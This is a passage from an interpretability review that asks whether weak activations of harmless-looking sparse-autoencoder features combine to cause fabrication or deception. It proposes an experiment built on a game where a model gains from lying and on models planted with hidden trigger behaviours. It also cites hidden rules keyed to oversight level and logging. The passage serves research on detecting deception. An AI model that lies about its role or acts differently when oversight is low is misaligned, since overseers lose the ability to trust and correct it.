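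A model may contain the information needed for a correct answer even when it gets such a question wrong. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear probes can read the sizes of numbers, and which of two is larger, from the activations of several models. But the models were right only 50–70% of the time when asked to compare an ordinary decimal with a number in scientific notation. Such errors can occur without a feature for "wrong answer" if something else, such as a habit learned from dates, has more influence on the output.

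### Inventing facts about familiar names

When a language model has no information about a person, it can say so or make something up. Its response seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they looked for SAE features that were active on one group but not the other. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguish real films and songs from invented ones.

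The researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, though, the model had declined to give a birth date for "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and after the change it answered 1 August 1994. The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own state, far too long to count as weak.

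The researchers also found a likely mechanism for these effects. Early attention heads combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract facts from that token. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced the later heads' attention to the name, while turning up the known-name feature increased it.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced it in more detail. The model declines to answer by default because features that are active in any conversation with a user turn on a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it had no record of him. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features, Claude named a sport, apparently at random.

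The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Several known-name and known-answer features were active, probably because the model recognised his name. They suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model didn't have the answer. When the researchers turned the known-name and known-answer features down far enough, the model declined to answer.

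The Karpathy error is the case in this section that comes closest to the strict claim. Several features with harmless labels were active together and contributed to a false statement in an ordinary conversation. Their activations were weak compared with those on a question about Michael Jordan. The mechanism resembles the one in the earlier example, where ten ordinary features switch off a protective feature.

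Two parts of the strict claim remain untested. The researchers compared the activations with those on one other prompt, not with each feature's maximum, and they changed the features as a group, so one feature might have been enough on its own. The weak activations also had the same kind of effect as strong ones. On a question about a less famous researcher, turning these features up made the model invent an answer, and the effect grew with their strength. Testing the features near their maximum would therefore have revealed the danger, which isn't true of the features in the LessWrong comment.

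The explanation is also incomplete. The interventions had to be large relative to normal activations, and turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a case in which detecting a fake name did not lead to a refusal. It describes a direction that perfectly separates fake names from real ones but pushes the output towards fabrication. When the model was asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the probability that it would begin by repeating the name was about 99%. The rest of its state, which mostly served to copy the name, was typically about 12 times as large as the component that detected the fake.

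How often models fabricate answers also depends on the type of question. A relation is linear if a model can get from a subject to the corresponding answer with one simple operation, whoever the subject is. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 kinds of question about invented subjects and found that they fabricated answers more often for linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The operation can produce a plausible answer even when the model has never encountered the subject, so the fabrication comes partly from an ordinary mechanism for recalling facts, which is harmless when the subject is real.

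### Errors that no feature marks

Some models may invent answers without anything unusual happening. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended, so it seems to answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default.

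Kazei found a feature that was active on every refusal. Its direction promotes openings such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei added this direction to the model's state on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. All 30 new answers began with a refusal phrase, but only about a third went on to refuse. Forcing the model to start with such a phrase worked just as well. The feature thus controls how an answer begins and has little effect on what the model knows.

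A search through all 32,768 features in the dictionary found no comparable feature for invented answers. The features most closely associated with wrong answers concerned topic, phrasing and format. An auditor would therefore see only harmless labels while the model made things up, as the LessWrong comment predicts. But Kazei's explanation, that the model tries to answer as usual without the fact it needs, doesn't require those features to combine.

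Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, so a model doesn't have to represent its own mistake anywhere. Ablating every harmless feature, individually or in any combination, could therefore fail to find a cause. A deceptive model, by contrast, has to use the information it is hiding. Kazei's search could also have missed a signal outside the SAE's dictionary, because the SAE was trained on an earlier version of the model and captured only about half the variance in its activations.

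Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that partly predicts factual errors in another small model, Gemma 2B. It is most active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "under investigation", and it separates wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Its label seems harmless, but an auditor could treat it as a warning because it suggests uncertainty.

Only one of these studies removed several features together to reduce errors in ordinary output. In *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), the researchers had Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles and used another model to score how much of each summary was unsupported, from 0 to 1. They fitted a regression that predicted these scores from the features active on the article before the model had written anything. The regression explained about 27% of the variation in scores on new examples. When the researchers set the ten most important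 features to zero, the average score on the worst quarter of the summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

The ten features could explain the fall, but almost any change would probably have lowered the average, because the researchers had picked the summaries with the highest scores. Those scores were already close to the maximum and had little room to rise. The experiment also doesn't separate the features' joint effect from their individual effects. The regression used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the article, so it was not designed to find groups of weak features.

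### Features that predict or correct faulty code

Anthropic tested its code-error feature on bugs in code the model was reading. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features linked to mistakes in code a model was about to write. They gave Gemma-2-2b short Python problems, each with three tests, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three. Among the features active just before the model began its answer, they chose the one that best predicted failure and the one that best predicted success.

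They describe the failure predictor as reliable because it has an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged programs that were really faulty) with recall (the share of faulty programs that were flagged), and a perfect detector scores 1. But only 29.9% of the model's programs passed. Someone who labelled every program faulty would have a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, which gives

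F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824

The table makes the same comparison for the other predictors, using the overall pass rates.

| What the feature predicts | F1 of the feature | F1 of always giving that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code, original model | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Faulty code, chat version | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Correct code, original model | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The failure feature gives a programmer almost no information beyond the pass rate. Both predictors in the original model had an AUROC of about 0.6, slightly better than chance. Neither feature has a label that suggests a bug. The failure feature promotes words such as "none", and the success feature seems to respond to formatting.

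Tahimic and Cheng also steered the model with a different feature, which was active more often before correct programs. This fixed 4.04% of the faulty programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the original pass rate, steering would fix about 28 of every 1,000 programs and break about 44, making the model worse overall. They suggest steering only when an error seems likely, but that would need a much better predictor of errors.

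Removing the same feature's direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the feature may be needed for writing any kind of code. The researchers chose another feature because it was active before faulty programs, but removing it fixed only 2.2% of those programs, compared with 5.5% for the control. Turning it up made the model repeat the digit 8.

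The failure to find a good error feature is consistent with the hypothesis that benign features combine to cause errors, but provides little support for it. Mistakes could depend on several features at once, which a search for the best single feature would miss. Or a small model may not know how to solve the problem, in which case its errors would be like the invented answers in Qwen3-1.7B. Steering with one feature cannot distinguish these explanations.

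### The same feature in a warning and in an attack

A feature's harmlessness can also depend on what surrounds it. *Learning from Negative Examples* identifies feature 8684, labelled as tracking code execution, as the most prominent feature shared by warnings and vulnerable code. Its activation was between 150 and 180 when the model wrote vulnerable code, whether directly or under a warning, and below 20 in secure code.

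The warnings included the vulnerable code, so a feature that responds to that code should be active in both cases. This makes the overlap less surprising. A better comparison would use warnings that describe the flaw only in words.

The study's main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on examples of vulnerable code. The trained model produced vulnerable code in 83.3% of its answers, compared with 16.7% before training. When each training example came with a warning such as "DO NOT USE", the figure was 76.7%, and every answer repeated the warning format. These percentages are consistent with about 30 answers per condition, which would be too few to rule out a modest benefit from the warnings.

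Setting four related features to zero while the model generated answers left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%. Keeping them at zero during further training reduced the rate to 0%. The paper attributes the first result to other features taking over, as in the substitution that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen proposed. That would be a problem for audits that remove a few features at a time, but the four features might also have had little influence on the behaviour.

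### Selection and hindsight

These cases give little idea of how common such errors are, because researchers tend to choose striking mistakes and publish the ones they can explain. Sandoval's repair fixed the error with 9.11 but not the one with 10.11, the only other pair on which the model failed. His error rates for other models are hard to use because they include figures such as 85% and 95%, which are impossible with the ten runs each supposedly came from. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments are more systematic, with 100 questions and ten randomly chosen features for comparison. But they left out names about which the model had only a little information, and the Karpathy example suggests that the mechanism is most likely to fail on such names.

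The explanations may also partly reflect hindsight. A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, a LessWrong post, used the tool Monitor to investigate why Llama said there were no "rs" in "berry". Neurons for currency and Indian cities were active, which the commenter connected with "Rs", an abbreviation for rupees. After the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

The explanation is plausible, but few people would have predicted it. Transluce's database contains descriptions of 458,752 neurons. If a similarly plausible explanation could link only one in 10,000 of them to a given mistake, there would still be about 46 candidates. A successful intervention rules out fewer of these candidates than it seems to, especially when there are few possible answers. On a question with two options, a model that is always wrong will become right about half the time if suppressing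 some neurons merely makes it guess.

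## How to test the hypothesis directly

None of the studies so far removed the weak activations of harmless features during a deceptive answer to see whether the answer changed. The new experiment proposed below would do that. Nobody has run it, though nearly all of its parts come from published methods. It tests the strict claim on one behaviour in one model, so a negative result would count against the claim only for that behaviour.

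### Choosing the behaviour

The test requires a graded score for the behaviour and an honest case to match each deceptive one. A game with a secret role, like the one in *The Secret Agenda*, would work. The experimenter compares prompts where the model gains from lying about its role with similar prompts where it gains nothing. The score is the log-odds of the false answer over the true one, measured at the token just before the answer. The model must reliably give the true answer when it has no reason to lie, since otherwise a false answer could be a mistake. For code errors, the experimenter could pair a programming problem that the model fails with a similar one that it solves, and measure the score at the point where the faulty program first goes wrong.

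Deceptive and honest prompts are hard to match closely, because small changes in wording affect many features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that putting a compatible adjective before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun. A difference in weak features between a deceptive and an honest prompt might therefore come from the wording. Comparing honest prompts with reworded honest prompts would show how much difference to expect from wording alone.

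### Checking that the features are harmless

Next, the experimenter has to check the label of every feature active at the chosen token against texts from that feature's whole activation range. A description written for the bottom fifth of the range should predict which new texts activate the feature at that strength.

Published labels can fail even simpler checks. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with a public label about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. Another feature's label mentioned third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

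The most thorough test of this kind concerns features for reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text, and took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature, such as "Wait", into text that contained no reasoning. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

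For 248 of the remaining features, a language model proposed what the feature detected, then wrote texts to try to disprove it. Some texts had the style of reasoning but contained none, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. Others reworded a text that had strongly activated the feature but kept its reasoning. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down".

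This was a strict test, because a feature that usually tracks reasoning could still fail if the language model found a few counterexamples within ten rounds. The models may still represent reasoning internally, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this representation may be spread over many features. They prove, for a simplified case, that a sparsity penalty keeps a recurring cue while suppressing a signal of fixed total strength that varies over many directions. The surviving share of that signal falls exponentially with the number of directions. If deception has this structure, a search for "deception features" would tend to find typical phrases and miss the more varied signal.

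A test of weak activations would need different thresholds from theirs. They counted a text without reasoning as a counterexample only if it activated the feature above 50% of its maximum, and a reworded text only if the activation was below 5%. Activations between 5% and 50% counted as neither, and that range includes most of the activations that matter for the strict claim.

A label alone can't establish that a feature is benign, so the experimenter also takes honest prompts, sets one feature at a time to zero and to several values up to its maximum, and checks whether the model starts to lie. Several values are needed because a feature can do more harm at moderate strength than at high strength, as the risky-code feature in Claude Mythos Preview did in some settings.

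In a pure conjunction, removing any one of the features on a deceptive prompt stops the lie, so the screen should not reject a feature for that reason alone. Doing so would discard the features the experiment is meant to find. The screen should also cover more than the features that best distinguish lies from honest answers. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied features in GPT-2 Small that distinguish one person's name from others, and found that more selective features tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56).

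### Removing only the weak activations

Let W be the set of features that passed the screen and whose activation is below 20% of their maximum. The experimenter subtracts their contributions from the model's state and lets the later layers continue from the result:

x′ = x − Σ aᵢdᵢ, summed over the features in W

This leaves the strong activations and the reconstruction error unchanged. A separate run removes only the activations above the cut-off. A feature's maximum can rise with more texts, so the experimenter should choose the full set of texts in advance and repeat the test with cut-offs of 10% and 30%.

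Suppose the average log-odds of a false answer is +2 on deceptive prompts and −2 on the matched honest ones. If removing W lowers the deceptive score from +2 to −1, the weak activations account for 75% of the gap. If it lowers the score only to +1.8, they account for 5%. A graded score matters because accuracy can hide a real effect. When Munigety removed one name feature, the model's preference for the right name fell by about 0.7, compared with an average of 3.73. Yet the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts with 15 such features removed at once.

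Removing only the weak activations and removing only the strong ones might each be enough to stop the lie. This result would support only a more modest version of the hypothesis, as with the neuron close to its threshold in the section on theory.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that replacing activations with either zeros or averages can put a model in a state that no real text would produce. Zero is normal for any one SAE feature, but less so for dozens of features that usually occur together. The experimenter can therefore repeat the test with each feature in W set to its activation on the matched honest prompt.

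The fixed reconstruction error may contain most of a weak signal, as in the sixteen-feature example with a strong training penalty. The experimenter can check this by swapping the errors between the deceptive and honest prompts while leaving all the features unchanged. If that stops the lie, the dictionary has missed an important part of the signal, and a negative result from removing W would mean little.

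### Searching for combinations

If removing W weakens the lie, the next step is to test whether its features' effects add up or interact. A set of 100 weak features has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 10³⁰ subsets in total. Testing every subset is impossible, but a random sample can be used to estimate each feature's separate effect and the interactions between pairs.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* used 256 runs per prompt to fit a model of 16 features and all their pairs, which has 137 coefficients. A model of 100 features and their pairs has 5,051 coefficients, so at the same ratio of runs to coefficients it would need about 9,400 runs per prompt. Adding triples would raise this to about 312,000. Even for 16 features, 256 runs gave only a rough estimate of what the pairs left unexplained, as the estimate changed by about 21% when the number of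 runs rose from 224 to 256.

Attribution can shorten the list of features. Multiplying a feature's activation by the slope of the score along its direction approximates the effect of removing the feature. One backward pass gives all the slopes. Keeping the top 20 features would leave 190 pairs to test. The experimenter should calculate the slopes on deceptive prompts, because a neuron that detects the conjunction may be off on honest ones, making the slope through it zero for all its inputs. This method would still miss a neuron whose response has levelled off, such as the capped one in the section on theory.

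The experimenter could also sort the 100 features into ten groups, test the 45 pairs of groups, and then divide the groups that show an effect. Effects within a group may cancel out, so the experimenter should repeat the test with different groupings. Koromilas and colleagues narrowed the search in a related way by restricting their SAE to learning interactions within a small space shared by all the features.

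More efficient sampling methods already exist for interactions between words in a prompt. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report that their method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs as an earlier method, SPEX, which needs about 20,000 to learn interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. ProxySPEX assumes that when a group of inputs interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. On two tasks, when they dropped one member from a strong interaction, the smaller group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

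Removing half the features at random, as in the earlier study of 16 features, would rarely leave a large conjunction intact. If each feature instead has a 90% chance of being kept, 43% of subsets contain all eight members of an eight-way conjunction. Most runs should therefore remove only a few features.

Measuring a high-order interaction directly is also noisy. *SPEX* (2025) warns that estimates of AND interactions can amplify small variations in the output. An eight-way interaction combines 256 scores, so if their errors are independent, the typical error in the result is 16 times that of a single score.

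These methods all start from a lie that has already occurred. Finding a dangerous combination from an honest prompt is much harder, because there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight features from 100, and if the lie requires all eight, adding any seven of them has no effect. An auditor could use this experiment to explain an observed deception, but not to rule out a dangerous combination that hasn't appeared yet.

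### Adding the weak activations to other prompts

Removing the weak activations shows whether they are necessary in the cases tested. To test whether they are sufficient, the experimenter copies the contributions of W from a run on a deceptive prompt and adds them to runs on matched honest prompts and on neutral prompts, such as simple factual questions with a true and a false answer.

Addition also complements removal, because removing features one at a time can miss those that substitute for one another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that addition has the opposite weakness. If an output needs both A and B, restoring only one of them to a state that lacks both does not produce the output.

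The experimenter should add the activations at their original strength, even though stronger activations would be more likely to produce a lie. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that its steering vectors were much larger than natural changes in the model's activations. In a Qwen model, shrinking one vector from full size to a natural size reduced its score on the paper's measure of effect from 0.544 to 0.007.

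Failure to cause a lie with activations at their natural strength would be weaker evidence than success. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found activation plateaus, where small changes to activations barely affect the output, even along the directions of SAE reconstruction errors. Weak activations that matter near the boundary between honesty and deception may therefore have no effect on a neutral prompt. If they cause a lie on matched honest prompts but not on neutral ones, they probably depend on other features in the original context.

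### Ruling out other explanations

Any change to the model's state might alter its answer, so the experimenter must compare the results with those from random directions of equal size. This control alone is weak. In the same Qwen model, a random direction scored 0.175, but a steering vector made for a different task scored 0.665, higher than the intended vector. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) adds a stricter control, the difference between the model's activations on two randomly paired prompts.

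The best controls for this experiment are equally weak features from other contexts. When adding features, the controls can come from unrelated prompts, matched for number, relative strength and total size. When removing features, the controls must be active at the same token. Liu and Deng (2026) used this kind of control in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They removed features that seemed to promote a particular word and, separately, features of matched size that were active at the same position. The chosen feature had the larger effect on that word in 88% to 100% of pairs, so removals of equal size can have different effects.

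Damage to the model may also be miscounted as deception. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) controls for this by comparing each steering vector with random directions that disrupt the output on unrelated prompts equally. The steering vectors kept a clear advantage, but each comparison used only 20 random directions, which is too few for a reliable significance test, and several hundred would be better.

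The result should also hold in a second dictionary, though the individual features need not match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that fail to recur have little effect individually, but groups of them can reflect a small set of directions that does recur. Weak features may well behave this way, so the experimenter should compare whole groups across dictionaries.

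Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, offers a way to make the comparison. Let δ₁ be the change in the model's output after a removal in one dictionary, and δ₂ the change after the matching removal in another. The mismatch is

ε = ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / ‖δ₁‖²

with both parts summed over the test inputs. Li counts a removal as carried over if ε is at most 0.25. In three settings with image models, 12% to 70% of matched features passed, and none passed when the second SAE had random directions. If the second dictionary replaces the whole weak group with one strong feature for deception, the combination came from the first dictionary.

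Finally, the experimenter should choose the features, cut-off and pairs on one set of prompts and test them on another with different wording. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the name features still activated similarly, but their effect on the output became much weaker. A group of features might likewise still activate on new prompts without causing the behaviour there.

### Planting a behaviour to find

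A negative result means little unless the method can find a combination that is known to exist. The experimenter can create one by training a small model to end its answer with "Good evening" only when the prompt mentions a river, a violin and a Tuesday. The training data should also include prompts with one or two of these cues, and long passages about just one of them, all paired with answers that lack the greeting. Outside those long passages, the cues should appear only in passing, and the experimenter must confirm that their features are below 20% of their maximum activation at the token being tested.

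Two more models would make the test stricter. In one, each of a dozen cues makes the greeting slightly more likely, as the summation reading predicts. In the other, a single obvious cue triggers the greeting. The person analysing the models shouldn't know which is which, and the method should detect a combination in the original model and the dozen-cue model but not in the single-cue model.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) provides a template. The team trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten facts in the prompt. A rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. Methods based on gradients distinguished the facts in the rule from the others with an AUROC above 0.79, whereas scores from SAE features were at chance. The SAE score for each fact depended on features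 whose descriptions mentioned that fact, so the failure doesn't show that removing features would fail too, but it does make a positive control essential.

Planting a behaviour in a model doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models that were supposed to have hidden behaviours. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a model with a planted behaviour should keep its general abilities, and that its text and activations should look natural on ordinary prompts.

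*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that models trained in different ways could show the same behaviour equally strongly but differ greatly in how easily an interpretability tool revealed it. The experimenter should therefore plant each behaviour with several training methods. A failure could also come from the SAE rather than the search. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a way to check SAE types on artificial data with known features, and found that one type improved its reconstructions without learning the true features. The search itself can be tested with less effort on *InterpBench* (2024), which supplies 86 transformers with known internal circuits.

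### What each reading predicts

The experimenter should decide in advance what would count as success. A reasonable standard for the strict claim is that removing the weak, benign features closes at least half of the gap between deceptive and honest prompts and has a larger effect than 95% of the control removals, and that adding the same features makes honest prompts produce lies. If removal closes less than a tenth of the gap, and the same procedure finds the planted combinations, that would be good evidence against the claim for that behaviour. Mislabelled features might fail the initial screen, so the experimenter should also put them through the later tests but report their results separately.

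| Test | Mislabelling | Summation | Conjunction | Strict claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read texts from the bottom of each feature's range | A missing meaning appears | Labels still fit | Labels still fit | No hidden deceptive meaning |
| Remove all the weak activations | Lying falls sharply | Lying falls sharply | Lying falls sharply | Little change |
| Remove only the strong activations | Lying mostly continues | Lying mostly continues | Lying mostly continues | Lying falls sharply |
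| Remove one weak feature | Large fall if it carries the missing meaning | Small fall | Most of the effect disappears | Little change |
| Measure interactions among weak features | Near zero | Near zero | Large and positive | Near zero |
| Add one weak feature to honest prompts | Some lying if it carries the missing meaning | Small shift towards lying | No effect | No more effect than controls |
| Add all the weak features to honest prompts | Lying appears | Lying appears | Lying appears | No more effect than controls |
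| Repeat with a second dictionary | The pattern may disappear | The total effect recurs, perhaps through one feature | The effect recurs and still needs several features | Still little effect |
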